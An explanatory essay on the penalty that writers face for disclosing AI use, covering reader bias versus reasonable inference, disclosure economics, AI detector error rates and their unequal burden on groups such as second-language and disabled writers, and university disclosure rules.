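A manager who trusts a colleague less after learning that ChatGPT wrote her report may be prejudiced against AI, or he may have correctly concluded that she did less of the thinking. Researchers cannot distinguish these cases by the size of the penalty.

The argument for calling the penalty a bias is that both groups of readers in a label experiment see the same text, and the quality of a text depends only on the text. The two groups should therefore give it the same average rating for quality, and if they don't, at least one group is wrong.

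This doesn't show which group is wrong. Readers who see the AI label may underrate the text, or readers who see the human label may overrate it, as Zhang and Gosline's "human favoritism" would suggest. The argument also applies only to ratings of quality. Someone who says she enjoyed a poem less is reporting her own experience, and she can hardly be mistaken about that as she could be about whether the poem rhymes.

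### Does quality depend only on the text?

The same words can make different claims depending on who wrote them. "I held my father's hand when he died" is a memory if a grieving son wrote it, but it describes an event that never happened if a chatbot made it up.

Accuracy depends partly on facts outside the text. A report that gives a town's population as 40,000 is accurate if 40,000 people live there, which readers can't tell from the report alone. The British readers who rated a news article as less accurate when it had an AI label were partly guessing about facts they couldn't see. Such a guess can be reasonable even if it is wrong about that particular article.

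For literature, the premise raises an old dispute about forged paintings. Dutton's *Artistic Crimes* begins with the embarrassment of critics who have praised a forgery. The painting looks the same after the truth comes out, which raises the suspicion that they praised it for the wrong reasons. Dutton answers that a work of art is also a performance, and that people can't understand what it achieves without some idea of how it was made. Similarly, a very fast piano recording impresses listeners less once they learn that an engineer sped up the tape, though it sounds the same.

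The philosophers Gregory Currie and David Davies identify the work of art with what the artist did. Currie takes a work to be a type of action, which more than one person could perform, while Davies takes it to be the particular performance that produced the object. On either view, a poem that a writer struggled with for months and an identical poem from a chatbot can be different works, and a reader can rate them differently without contradicting herself.

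These views justify a lower rating only for some texts and some questions. People judge a boiler manual by whether it is useful, and few care what its author achieved. Even with a poem, a reader may admire the poet less after learning that a machine wrote it, but she has no reason to change her mind about whether it rhymes.

If readers were responding only to the achievement behind a story, the penalty should shrink when researchers ask about qualities visible on the page, such as coherence. Raj, Berg and Seamans tested this and found no reliable reduction, although they could have missed a modest one. A story does not become less coherent because AI wrote it, so this result is some of the better evidence that part of the penalty is a bias.

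The achievement view also requires readers to know how much of the achievement was the writer's. A novelist who had AI correct her commas has achieved almost as much as one who corrected her own. In the same researchers' final experiments, a story credited to "a human using AI" lost about as much appeal as one credited to AI alone. Readers who marked it down because they thought the writer had achieved less had to assume how much of the work was hers, since the label didn't specify it.

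### Sincerity in personal writing

The origin of the words matters most in an apology, a condolence letter or a love letter, because the recipient wants to know whether the writer means it. A friend who spends an evening looking for the right words shows more care for the friendship than one who types a short prompt, even if the prompted letter reads better. The participant in Nakano and colleagues' experiment who doubted an apology that was supposedly 10% AI may therefore have been making a reasonable inference about the writer's sincerity rather than misjudging the prose.

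But people also send birthday cards with verses by strangers, and the recipients don't feel cheated. They know the sender didn't write the verse but did choose the card and remember the date. A person can likewise mean every word of an apology that AI helped her phrase, particularly if she finds writing hard. AI help therefore weakens the evidence of sincerity without proving that the writer is insincere. If she apologises for being late, being on time for the next year is better evidence that she meant it than the wording of her apology.

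### Effort as a sign of quality

Readers may care about effort even when nobody's sincerity is in doubt. In psychology, the effort heuristic is the habit of judging a work's quality by the effort behind it. Justin Kruger and colleagues tested it in 2004 by giving people different accounts of how long the same work had taken.

| What people judged | Time it supposedly took | Result |
|---|---|---|
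| A poem | 4 or 18 hours | Better ratings and a higher estimated price at 18 hours |
| Two paintings | 4 or 26 hours | People tended to prefer whichever painting had supposedly taken longer |
| A piece of medieval armour | 15 or 110 hours | Better ratings at 110 hours, especially when the picture was blurred |

In the painting experiment, half the participants were told that *12 Lines* had taken 4 hours and *Big Abstract* 26, and the other half were told the reverse. People who described themselves as art experts relied on the hours about as much as novices did. The armour result suggests that people rely on effort more when they can't see the work clearly.

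Of the three experiments, the one with the poem is closest to putting an AI label on a text, but its result is less secure than the painting result. FORRT's *The effort heuristic*, an entry in a catalogue of replications, reports that Ziano and colleagues (2023) tried to repeat the first two experiments. The painting result held up but the poem result did not, and a revised second attempt with the poem gave mixed results.

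The conclusions people draw from effort also depend on what they have in mind at the time. Cho and Schwarz (2008), in *Of great art and untalented artists*, prompted some participants with the idea that good art takes effort and others with the idea that it takes talent, and their inferences from effort changed accordingly. A reader who thinks good writing takes talent may not mind that a story took minutes to write.

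Judging writing by the effort behind it is sensible when the writers are human. *Creativity and aesthetic evaluation of AI-generated artworks* describes effort as a generally reliable sign of quality, because paintings, papers and books that take longer usually turn out better, although inspiration sometimes produces something excellent quickly. Extra time helps because a person who spends ten hours on a page can revise it. A chatbot can write a good or bad page in seconds, so the short time is very weak evidence of the page's quality. A reader who marks the page down as rushed is applying a rule of thumb that doesn't work for chatbots.

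How much of the disclosure penalty comes from readers' beliefs about writing time is uncertain. In Todasco and Cesare's experiment, readers who saw the AI label tended to enjoy the story more the longer they thought it had taken to write (a correlation of 0.37). But the label did not reliably lower ratings, even though it made readers guess much shorter writing times. Stories with no author line had the lowest average rating, although readers' typical guess for them was about 12 times as long as for stories with the AI label.

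Attitudes to AI made a clearer difference. People who disliked AI were less willing to recommend a story under the AI label than under the human one, while people who liked AI showed no such gap. Both groups read the same stories under the same labels, so if they were all trying to estimate how good the story was, their opinion of AI was biasing their judgement.

### What a good text says about its writer

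Whether an AI label is relevant depends on what the evaluation is meant to measure. An evaluator can judge the text itself or use it as evidence about the person who wrote it.

Castellacci, Ciarli and colleagues (2026) apply this distinction to science in *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Scientific Research*. Computer help is cheating in competitive chess because the game exists to test unaided reasoning. Science exists to produce knowledge, so the result matters, but they think how it was reached matters too, because other researchers may be unable to reconstruct how an AI arrived at it. Universities also use papers to decide whom to hire and promote, which involves predicting a researcher's future work. If a committee can't separate the researcher's contribution from the AI's, a good paper is weaker evidence of what that researcher will do next.

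An invented example shows how much weaker. Suppose half of all writers are strong, half are weak, and both kinds are equally likely to use AI. The table gives the chance that each kind of writer produces a good text.

| | Strong writer | Weak writer | Chance that the writer of a good text is strong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 80% | 20% | 80% |
| With AI | 90% | 80% | 53% |

If 80 of 100 strong writers and 20 of 100 weak writers produce a good text working alone, strong writers account for 80% of the good texts. If 90 of the strong writers and 80 of the weak ones produce a good text with AI, that share falls to 90 of 170, or 53%.

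An evaluator who learns that AI helped with a good text should therefore lower her estimate of the writer's skill. She has no reason to lower her rating of the text, because she has read it and knows it is good. If she were unsure, the label should make her more confident that it is good, since in this example 85% of AI-assisted texts are good, compared with 50% of unaided ones.

The 53% depends on what share of AI users are strong writers. If 60% were weak, a good AI-assisted text would leave a 43% chance that its writer was strong, compared with 63% if 60% were strong. An evaluator who doesn't know this share should be less sure of her estimate.

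The 80% figure applies to writers who really worked alone. Suppose that half of the writers who disclose nothing, strong and weak alike, also used AI. The strong ones would then produce a good text 85% of the time and the weak ones 50% of the time. A good text without a disclosure would then have an 85 in 135 chance, or 63%, of coming from a strong writer.

Disclosure should now lower the evaluator's estimate by 10 percentage points instead of 27. If she still assumes that silent writers worked unaided, she will overestimate them by 17 points, and those who disclose will look worse by comparison than they should. If every silent writer had used AI, she could infer nothing about skill from the label.

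### Checking before marking down

Evaluators can check some of the doubts that an AI label raises. For example, chatbots sometimes invent references. An audit of 2.5 million biomedical papers, cited by Castellacci and colleagues, found one invented reference for every 2,828 papers from 2023 and one for every 277 from early 2026. An AI label is therefore a fair reason to check a paper's references, but not to lower its rating before checking.

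Fabricated references are still rare. If half of the papers from early 2026 used AI, and AI caused the entire increase, there would be about one fabricated reference per 146 AI-assisted papers. Lowering the score of all 146 would penalise at least 145 papers whose references were real.

Leysen and colleagues make a similar argument about reviewers who rate identical papers lower when AI ran the experiments. They write that doubt about those experiments may be justified, but that it should lead the reviewer to scrutinise the evidence, code and data. They compare disclosure statements with authors' names, which many conferences hide from reviewers so that knowing who wrote a paper doesn't influence its rating. They also ask whether a paper deserves a lower rating because a master's student, rather than the principal investigator, collected the data.

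The student comparison gives some support to both sides. A reviewer who learned that a beginner had run a delicate experiment alone would have some cause for concern, and methods sections exist partly to disclose such things. But she could check the measurements, and if they were sound, it would be odd to keep the score low because a beginner had taken them.

A busy reviewer may reply that she can't check everything, and that the label helps her predict errors she would otherwise miss. This is a fair point, and we can roughly estimate how much it justifies. Suppose the label raises the chance of a serious hidden error from 2% to 6%, and that each error she misses eventually adds ten hours of work. Skipping the check then adds an average of 12 minutes of work for an unlabelled text and 36 minutes for a labelled one. If a check takes 20 minutes, she should check only the labelled texts.

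If a check takes an hour, neither kind of text is worth checking, and a very small deduction for the labelled texts may be the best she can do. If a serious error would lower a text's rating by two points out of five, an extra 4 percentage points of risk justifies a deduction of only 0.08 points.

The penalties in experiments can be much larger than that. In Li and colleagues' experiment, raters who were confident writers took 0.32 stars off essays when they learned that AI had drafted them. If hidden errors worth two stars each were to justify this penalty, essays with the label would have to be 16 percentage points more likely to contain one. That is hard to believe of a 250-word essay about taxing junk food, which a rater can read in a minute.

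Checking labelled texts more often can itself create a bias against them. Suppose 5% of texts contain an error, whether or not AI helped with them, and an editor checks every labelled text but only a tenth of the others. Out of 1,000 texts of each kind, she will find about 50 errors in the labelled ones and 5 in the unlabelled ones. If she forgets how few unlabelled texts she checked, AI-assisted texts will seem ten times as likely to contain an error. She can avoid this by comparing error rates only among the texts she has checked, provided she picks the unlabelled ones at random.

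Distrust also doesn't guarantee that anyone will check. The Greek teachers described earlier thought less of the AI grader than of a human one, yet they corrected its harsh grade less. An institution that wants a disclosure statement to prompt closer reading should tell its evaluators what to look at.

### Accurate on average and wrong about a person

An evaluator who can't check may judge a writer by what she believes about AI users in general. Economists call this statistical discrimination. Edmund Phelps and Kenneth Arrow developed the idea in the early 1970s to explain how employers might treat applicants differently by race or sex even without disliking anyone. An employer has only an imperfect test of each applicant's ability, so he also relies on what he believes about the applicant's group.

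Phelps's version comes down to a weighted average:

estimated skill = *w* × test result + (1 − *w*) × group average

The weight *w* lies between 0 and 1 and is higher when the test is more reliable. Suppose two writers each score 80 on a writing sample, and average skill is 70 among people who write alone and 60 among people who use AI. With *w* = 0.6, the evaluator estimates the first writer's skill at 76 and the second's at 72. The AI user's estimate is 4 points lower only because AI users have a lower average. With a more reliable sample and *w* = 0.9, the estimates are 79 and 78, so the group hardly matters.

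Estimates like these can be correct on average and still treat individuals badly. In the example with strong and weak writers, suppose an employer knows exactly who used AI and interviews only people with at least a 60% chance of being strong. Out of 100 strong writers who used AI, 90 produced a good text, but she rejects all 90 because she correctly estimates that an AI user with a good text has only a 53% chance of being strong.

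People usually defend statistical discrimination by saying it is accurate, but that defence fails if the evaluator is wrong about the group averages. Some managers in Reif and colleagues' hiring experiment must have been wrong about them, because managers who used AI and those who didn't favoured opposite candidates for the same task.

Arrow pointed out that such a belief can also become true because people respond to it. In his example, workers who expect employers to overlook their skills have less reason to acquire them. Similarly, strong writers who expect a penalty for disclosing AI use may stop using AI or stop disclosing it. If only a third of those who still disclose are strong writers, the chance that a good AI-assisted text came from a strong writer falls from 53% to 36%. Evaluators would then see their low opinion of writers who disclose AI use confirmed, although their own penalty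 had helped drive the strong writers out of that group.

The comparison with race and sex is limited because most writers choose whether to use AI, and that choice can directly affect what they produce. Many countries forbid employers to judge applicants by race or sex even when the group averages really do differ. The case for making employers ignore AI use is weaker. A writer can still object when an evaluator relies on a group average but could easily have learned about the individual.

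### A test in three questions

An evaluator who is tempted to lower a rating because of an AI label can ask:

1. What is the assessment meant to measure?
2. Does AI use bear on it?
3. Has the evaluator already seen better evidence?

An AI label should change a rating only if AI use is relevant to what the assessment measures. In that case, a lower rating can be reasonable until better evidence is available, as long as the reduction is no larger than the label justifies.

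| What the evaluator judges | Does AI use bear on it? | Better evidence | Is a lower rating reasonable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rhythm of a poem | No | The poem itself | No |
| The accuracy of a news report | Yes, if AI supplied or reworded facts | A fact-check | Only before the check |
| The sincerity of an apology | Often | How the writer behaves afterwards | Perhaps at first |
| An applicant's unaided writing skill | Yes | Something the applicant wrote under supervision | Only without such a text |

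It is sometimes unclear whether a rating question is about the text or its author. "How creative is this story?" may refer to either. A lower score under an AI label is reasonable if the reader is judging the author's creativity, but not if they are judging the plot's. Researchers could ask about the plot and the author in separate questions, and institutions can do the same on their marking forms.

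The third question matters most when the evaluator knows the writer. An editor who has worked with a reporter for ten years has read her notes and heard her defend her stories. If the reporter discloses that AI drafted her latest article, the editor should check its facts, but he has little reason to change his mind about whether she can write.

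## Who bears the cost of disclosure

Readers can be reasonable in rating a text lower because it was written with AI, and the disclosure system can still be unfair. Writers who don't disclose their AI use avoid the penalty that honest users face. The penalty may also affect some social groups more than others, either because readers react more strongly when members of those groups disclose AI use or because those members need AI help more often.

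### The choice between disclosure and silence

Recall that a writer who has used AI and cares only about her rating will disclose only if that costs her less, on average, than staying silent. If disclosure costs *D* points, exposure costs *E* points and the chance of exposure is *p*, she discloses when

*D* < *p* × *E*

If disclosing AI use lowers a writer's score by 6 points (*D*) and being exposed after staying silent lowers it by 15 (*E*), silent writers lose fewer points on average whenever the chance of exposure (*p*) is below 40%. At a 10% chance, they lose an average of 1.5 points, so a writer who honestly discloses loses 4.5 points more.

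Many writers will give up some points to avoid misleading their readers. A writer willing to give up 3 points will disclose once *p* passes 20%.

We can reasonably assume that *E* is larger than *D*, since Schilke and Reimann found that trust fell further after exposure than after an admission. But exposure can also hurt writers who have followed the rules. *No One Has Run the AI Studies* (Saunders, 2026) describes two professors who faced public criticism and ended up defending themselves after other people ran their newspaper articles through Pangram, a commercial AI detector. Ricardo Hausmann had used AI to shorten an essay for the Financial Times, which broke a rule he said he hadn't known about. Zvezdelina Stankova had used AI to edit an article for the San Francisco Standard, which allows it.

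Disclosure doesn't always protect a writer from accusations either. *The Hidden Cost of Disclosure*, from the University of Economics – Varna, summarises a 2025 study by Vetter and colleagues in which undergraduates who disclosed AI use were more likely to face accusations than those who hid it. The students chose whether to disclose, so those who did may have used AI more. If disclosure does lead to accusations, though, *D* should include the harm they cause.

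Coauthors can share the reputational penalty for disclosing AI use. *AI and the research assistant* (2026), a study of economics working papers, models a team that discloses AI use without naming the person who used it. Suppose readers think there is a 40% chance that a paper with no disclosure involved AI. Disclosure then raises the perceived chance that a sole author used AI from 40% to 100%, but for each of four coauthors it raises that chance only from 10% to 25%. The model therefore predicts that larger teams will disclose more readily, but the study found that solo papers were overrepresented among those that disclosed, which suggests that authors consider more than their reputations.

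### Why silence does not give writers away

Economists have a well-known argument that nobody should gain by staying silent, which Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published in 1981. *Verifiable Disclosure with Strategic Withholding* (Jiang, 2023) illustrates it with firms whose values are spread evenly between 0 and 1. If every firm is silent, buyers pay the average value, 1/2. Firms worth more than that gain by proving it. Buyers then realise that the silent firms are all worth less than 1/2, and pay only 1/4 for them. Firms worth between 1/4 and 1/2 now disclose too, buyers pay only 1/8 for those still silent, and the process continues until every firm has disclosed.

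If writing worked like this, disclosure rules would be unnecessary. People who used no AI would prove it, those who used a little would then say how little, and readers would soon assume that anyone who said nothing had used AI for everything.

But the argument depends on conditions that writing doesn't meet. *Disclosure models* (Duke University, 2025) lists two: the audience knows that the sender has information, and disclosure costs nothing. *Optimal disclosure decisions when there are penalties for nondisclosure* (Dye, 2017) gives a third: the sender's statements must be truthful.

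A writer can hardly prove that she did not use AI, whereas a firm can open its accounts to an auditor. Drafts and notes are some evidence, but most readers never see them, and anyone can type "I used no AI". In the experiment by Carnevale and colleagues, an employee who rejected AI got no better ratings than one who said nothing. Writers who did not use AI therefore gain little by saying so. Dye describes a similar problem in markets, where sellers with bad news can stay silent and pass for sellers who have no information to disclose and cannot prove that they have none. In the same way, people who used AI can pass for people who didn't.

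Disclosure also has a cost. Suppose each of Jiang's firms must pay 0.1 to prove its value. A firm worth 0.2 would have 0.1 left after paying. It would get the same amount by staying silent along with all the less valuable firms, because buyers would pay the average value of that group, which is 0.1. The process therefore stops there, and the bottom fifth of firms never disclose.

Part of the penalty writers face comes from disclosure itself. Schilke and Reimann found that disclosing AI use lowered trust even among people who already knew about it. A writer may therefore do better by staying silent, even when her readers suspect she used AI.

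She may also not know what her readers want. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Silence is Safest* (2018) gives this uncertainty as another reason the argument can fail. In Reif and colleagues' hiring experiment, managers' own AI use affected which candidates they favoured, so an applicant who doesn't know which kind of manager will read her application may prefer to say nothing.

Concealment also harms people who write without AI. When some writers use AI without saying so, a good text with no disclosure is weaker evidence of skill, so a strong writer who didn't use AI gets less credit for their work.

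### When a heavier penalty backfires

A teacher who wants to discourage AI use might take more points off work that discloses it. This works only up to a point, because a self-interested writer will choose whichever loses fewer points, disclosure or silence. Under the table's assumptions, a writer who stays silent has a 50% chance of being exposed and loses 15 points if that happens, for an average loss of 7.5 points.

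| Penalty for disclosure | What a self-interested writer does | Average cost of using AI |
|---|---|---|
| 4 points | Discloses | 4 points |
| 6 points | Discloses | 6 points |
| 9 points | Stays silent | 7.5 points |
| 12 points | Stays silent | 7.5 points |

If a writer stops disclosing by the time the penalty reaches 9 points, raising it from 4 points to 6 makes using AI less attractive to them, but raising it from 9 to 12 has no effect. The second increase only takes another 3 points from people who disclose on principle.

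Writers disagree about how likely exposure is. If their guesses are spread evenly between 0% and 100%, then 60% of self-interested writers will disclose when the penalty is 6 points, 40% when it is 9 and 20% when it is 12.

Dye shows that punishing concealment more severely, or detecting more of it, can also backfire. In his model, a seller who hides what he knows about an asset's value must pay the buyer damages if someone finds out. Sellers disclose less often when the damages are larger or discovery is more likely. One plausible reason is that buyers who expect compensation will pay more for an asset whose seller says nothing.

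The result may not carry over to essays, because nobody compensates their readers. But strict enforcement could make silence more valuable in another way, by convincing readers that writers who stay silent didn't use AI. Writers who disclose would then look worse by comparison. Better enforcement can therefore increase the penalty for disclosing as well as the penalty for staying silent.

Wu, Zhang and Mehra (2026), in *When Is Self-Disclosure Optimal?*, model how disclosure rules affect an online platform and its creators. Viewers in the model think less of content labelled as AI, and even less of creators caught hiding AI use. Mandatory disclosure increases transparency and can raise the platform's profit, but it leaves creators worse off overall. It is the platform's best choice only when AI content is fairly valuable but not dominant, and AI saves a moderate amount of money. These results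 come from a mathematical model rather than data, but journals and universities may face a similar conflict of interest, since they receive the information while writers face the lower evaluations.

### What detectors add to the chance of exposure

A detector affects *p* only if someone uses it, it catches the text, and someone acts on the result. If a journal scans half of its submissions, catches 90% of the AI-written ones and acts on every flag, *p* is 45%. With *D* = 6 and *E* = 15, that is just enough to make disclosure worthwhile. If the detector catches only 70%, *p* falls to 35% and disclosure is no longer worthwhile.

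Catch rates vary far more than this. In *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing*, Nakajima and Mizuno (2026) had 23 versions of AI models rewrite scientific abstracts published between 2009 and 2018. They sent 400 rewrites from each version to Pangram, which missed 6.5% of them for one version and 79.8% for another. So even if a journal scanned every paper and acted on every flag, *p* would range from about 20% to 94%, and whether a writer was better off disclosing would depend on which AI model they used. Pangram also missed more of the rewrites in the health sciences (45%) than in the social sciences (27%).

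These figures can change quickly. Nakajima and Mizuno also trained their own detectors, using only older models from the same company as the model they were testing. The detectors caught more than 85% of the rewrites from each of 18 newer versions, but only 27% and 4% from the other two. On 30 September 2026, Pangram retired the version they had tested. An institution that relies on last year's accuracy figures could be badly wrong about *p*.

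Detectors also create a risk for people who never used AI, because they can flag human-written text as AI, which is called a false positive. Nakajima and Mizuno measured the false positive rate on 5,000 of the original abstracts. The research group Epoch AI tested three commercial detectors on 495 pre-ChatGPT passages by established writers. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) reports a test of the newer Pangram 4 on web pages from a control period, when there should have been almost no AI text.

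| Human-written text | Detector | Wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 scientific abstracts | Pangram 3.3.2 | 1 |
| 495 passages from blogs, fiction and science | Pangram 3.3.2 | 0 |
| The same 495 passages | GPTZero | 0 |
| The same 495 passages | Originality.ai | 19 |
| 20,100 web pages | Pangram 4 | 2 |

Finding no errors in 495 passages is encouraging, but it is still compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.6%.

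The number of human-written essays wrongly flagged depends heavily on the detector. Suppose a university scans 10,000 essays, 8,000 of which students wrote without AI. Pangram would wrongly flag about 2 of those 8,000 at its rate in the abstracts test, and Originality.ai would wrongly flag about 300 at the rate Epoch AI found. Nakajima and Mizuno ran 23 specialised detectors side by side to miss as little AI text as possible. They caught almost all of it but wrongly flagged 11.9% of human abstracts, a rate that would flag about 950 of the 8,000 essays.

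In *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, Jabarian and Imas (2025) suggest that institutions start from a "policy cap", the highest rate of false accusations they will accept. In their tests, Pangram was the only detector that stayed below a cap of 0.5% without losing accuracy. Even that cap would allow 40 false accusations among the 8,000 students.

Such a cap does not solve the problem of permitted AI use. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026) reports a test of two detectors, Pangram and GPTZero, on research abstracts from 2013 to 2015. Neither flagged the originals, but after a light AI edit, Pangram flagged 64% of them and GPTZero 38%. Under a rule that allows light editing, many of these flags would fall on people who had followed the rule. Disclosing is in such a writer's own interest, because a 64% chance of losing 15 points is an expected loss of 9.6 points,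 compared with a certain loss of 6 for disclosing.

Some detectors return a "mixed" verdict for text they classify as partly AI-written, but treating this verdict as proof of AI use is risky. When Isley and colleagues ran GPTZero on admissions essays from before ChatGPT, its false positive rate rose about tenfold once they counted "mixed" verdicts as AI and accepted lower confidence.

An innocent writer may also struggle to defend herself. *The misclassification of autistic writing as AI-generated* (Chambers and Kelley, 2026) points out that AI detectors give no evidence comparable to the copied passage a plagiarism checker can show. A detector's flag is a reason to ask how the text was written, but it can't establish on its own that the writer used AI.

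### False accusations and who receives them

Concern that AI detectors treat some groups unfairly goes back to a 2023 study by Liang and colleagues. They ran seven detectors on 91 essays that Chinese students had written for TOEFL, a test of English as a foreign language, and on 88 essays by American eighth-graders. On average, the detectors wrongly flagged 61.3% of the TOEFL essays and 5.1% of the American ones as AI-written.

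Liang and colleagues blamed perplexity, a measure of how poorly a language model predicts each next word. AI text tends to be predictable, and so does the writing of people with a limited vocabulary. *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2025), a thesis that reproduces the study, reports that simplifying the vocabulary of the American essays made the detectors flag more of them, which supports this explanation.

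The 61.3% figure is out of date. In *Different Time, Different Language*, Al Ali, Helcl and Libovický (2026) ran the same essays through Plagramme, a current commercial detector. It wrongly flagged 23.1% of the TOEFL essays and none of the American ones, which is a clear improvement but still a large gap. Perplexity no longer explains the gap, since Plagramme's scores were almost unrelated to how predictable the essays were. In Czech, Al Ali and colleagues found no systematic bias in any of three kinds of detector. Czech learners' essays were less predictable than native speakers', probably because grammar mistakes are hard for a language model to predict.

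*Detecting AI-Generated Essays in Writing Assessment* (2026) notes that Liang and colleagues used a small dataset, and that carefully developed detectors need not be biased against second-language writers. Based on its own test, Pangram claims a false positive rate of 0.02% on second-language English, compared with 1.4% for its competitor Turnitin. Results on the TOEFL essays also call for some caution, because developers may have tuned their products on such well-known essays.

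Free detectors can be much worse. *Style as a Confound* (Park, Jeong and Kim, 2026) tested 13 publicly available detectors on manuscripts that second-language writers had sent to a professional editing company. On texts from before ChatGPT, the detectors' false positive rates ranged from 0% to 100%. Human editing did not reliably protect the writers. After editing, one detector's false positive rate rose from 25.2% to 31.6%, while another's fell from 16.7% to 7.6%. The study had no manuscripts by native speakers for comparison, so it shows that these detectors are unreliable but not that they are biased against second-language writers.

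The evidence on disabled writers is much thinner. Chambers and Kelley ran a detector that OpenAI released in 2019 on about 60,000 Reddit posts from autism forums and general forums. It flagged 1.9% of posts from the autism forums and 1.5% of the others. When they cut longer posts to 300 words, the figures were 1.7% and 1.2%. The gap is statistically reliable, but they could only guess from the forum who was autistic, and results from a 2019 detector are weak evidence about current ones.

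People also make false accusations of AI use. Chambers and Kelley cite a 2023 self-report survey in which 10% of American teenagers said someone had falsely accused them of using AI for an assignment. Black teenagers reported this twice as often as white and Latino teenagers.

### Race and gender

Readers might also react differently to the same disclosure depending on who makes it. To test this, Cheong, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Penalizing Transparency?*, showed 1,970 people a health news article written by a human. They varied the author's photo, name and biography to suggest different races (Asian, Black or White) and genders (man, woman or non-binary). Half of the participants also saw a note saying that the article "was created with assistance from Artificial Intelligence (AI) tools". All participants rated the article's trustworthiness, comprehensiveness and quality, and how likely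 they were to share it.

The note lowered the ratings by less than 0.15 points on a seven-point scale. The penalty did not differ reliably by the author's race or gender, but the experiment could not have detected a modest difference. By a rough calculation, the penalties for men and women would have had to differ by about twice the average penalty for the difference to be statistically reliable.

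Cheong and colleagues then collected 2,520 ratings of the same article from two AI models, GPT-4o-mini and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The models rated the article 0.112 and 0.133 points lower when it disclosed AI help. Without the disclosure, GPT-4o-mini rated Black authors 0.137 points above Asian authors, and Qwen rated women 0.133 points above men. These gaps mostly disappeared when the article disclosed AI help, although a small one between Black and Asian authors remained in GPT-4o-mini's ratings.

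Disclosure therefore lowered these AI raters' scores more for Black authors and women, but it also made the scores more equal across groups. Whether that is unfair depends on the comparison. A woman stands to lose more by disclosing than a man does, but if both disclose, they receive similar scores. Both models are small and old, so current AI evaluators may behave differently.

The clearest sign that human evaluators penalise women more than men for using AI comes from a code-review experiment that Acar and colleagues reported in Harvard Business Review. The penalty was also larger for older workers. On an 11-point scale, competence ratings fell by 0.83 points for women and 0.41 for men, according to Dataconomy. Ratings of the code itself hardly changed.

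The difference between the two falls is less certain than either fall. It is 0.42 points, and the published statistics imply a margin of error of about 0.48, so it could be due to chance. But Fortune (2026) reported a similar result in hiring, where an identical AI-assisted CV raised doubts about competence twice as often under a woman's name as under a man's.

Another difference is that the engineers rated a person's competence, in a field where people often underestimate women, while the news readers in Cheong and colleagues' study mainly rated an article. A gender difference may appear only when people judge the writer. Researchers could test this by asking readers of a labelled article how competent its author is.

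Some people may avoid the penalty by not using AI at all, but they lose whatever help it would have given them. HR Reporter's *‘Competence penalty’* describes research on nearly 29,000 engineers at a technology company, which found that fear of looking less competent discourages employees, especially women and older workers, from using AI.

### Equal penalties and unequal needs

Even if readers penalise every disclosure equally, the penalty can burden one group more than another. Suppose disclosing AI use lowers a paper's rating by 6 points. A researcher who writes in her second language uses AI to correct nine papers out of ten, and a native speaker uses it for two out of ten. If both always disclose, her ratings fall by an average of 5.4 points per paper and his by 1.2. An experiment like Cheong and colleagues' would show no discrimination here, because the penalty for each disclosure is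 the same.

A writer who uses AI to correct her English may still be better off after the disclosure penalty. If the corrections raise her rating by 10 points and disclosure lowers it by 6, she gains 4. But a colleague who can pay a human editor for the same corrections keeps all 10 points if the rule requires disclosure only of AI help. The rule then favours the writer with more money, even though both had help with their English.

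Asking everyone to disclose human help as well would make the rule the same for both kinds of help, but raters might still penalise AI help more. Reif and colleagues found that people thought less of employees who got help from AI than of those who got help from another source.

Disabled writers can face the same problem. A dyslexic student may use AI to correct spelling that a human proofreader would otherwise have checked, and a writer who can't type for long may use it to tidy up dictated notes. If they say only that they used AI, readers may assume it did much more, but explaining why they needed it means revealing a disability to someone who is about to evaluate them.

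Taking points off for AI corrections can be fair when a course is meant to test a student's unaided English. In other courses, it penalises the student for her first language.

Researchers can mostly only guess how readers respond to these disclosures. Neither Cheong and colleagues nor Acar and colleagues varied the writer's first language or disability. Readers might be more lenient if they knew that a writer was dyslexic or working in her third language, or they might doubt her ability more. Researchers could test this by showing people the same text with a note that AI corrected the grammar, and giving only some of them the writer's reason for using it. Another group should read that a human editor made the corrections, since many of these writers would otherwise have to pay for one.

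## Disclosure rules in schools and university admissions

Teachers have a better reason than most readers to ask how a text was written, because they often set work to find out what a student can do. A student who has AI write a history essay may hand in a good essay without learning any history. But the teacher who reads the disclosure statement usually marks the essay too, so the disclosure could affect the mark.

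### What universities ask students to disclose

Universities often call an AI disclosure statement a declaration. The University of Birmingham's *Acknowledging and Citing the Use of Generative AI by Students* recommends requiring every student to declare whether they used AI in an assignment. Under its model wording, adapted from University College London, students either name the tool and describe how they used it, or confirm that they have not presented AI-generated content as their own.

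Writing a declaration can also help students learn. The University of New Mexico's *AI Use Notes* argues that students have to work out whether AI helped with an assignment or did it for them, and why they accepted a particular suggestion.

Some instructors want much more detail. According to QS Insights Magazine, Princeton and Georgetown require detailed explanations, which typically cover the prompts a student entered, how they edited the output and whether they checked it. Other instructors ask for the full chat history. This lets a teacher see whether the argument came from the student or the AI, and in a research project it helps others reproduce the work.

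Long records of AI use are unpopular, however. In *Wording Matters* (2026), a study of how students and teachers respond to different AI rules, both groups liked a disclosure rule best. Several students found writing a statement easier than marking every AI-generated passage or submitting a complete chat. In *Participatory, not Punitive* (2026), a project in which a design class drafted its own AI policy, a student contributor calls chat logs tedious for graders as well and proposes that students instead write two or three sentences on how and why they used AI.

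A university can also decide in advance how much AI help to allow on each assignment. At King's College London, the staff who teach a subject decide how students may use AI in it. *Evaluation in the Age of AI* (Chowdhury and Khan, 2026) recommends the AI Assessment Scale, which matches different levels of AI involvement to different kinds of assessment. Teachers can then make students practise one skill unaided and let them use AI for the rest. In a course on American political parties, Saunders uses only two levels, "AI allowed" and "AI prohibited", because a rule such as "brainstorming but not drafting" leaves a vague middle ground.

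An article in Times Higher Education points out that when rules rely on declarations alone, a student can have AI generate an entire assignment and satisfy the requirement either by acknowledging it or by falsely writing "I did not use AI". King's College London can't check declarations with software, because it has chosen not to switch on the AI score in Turnitin, a widely used plagiarism checker. *King's guidance on generative AI for teaching, assessment and feedback* describes detection tools as unreliable at best.

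### How markers respond

Some academics lower marks for AI use that the rules allow. Times Higher Education's *Academics 'marking students down' when they suspect AI use* (2025) describes interviews by Jiahui Luo and Phillip Dawson with 33 academics in China's Greater Bay Area, around Hong Kong and Guangzhou. Humanities lecturers were more likely than others to criticise AI use and take marks off for it.

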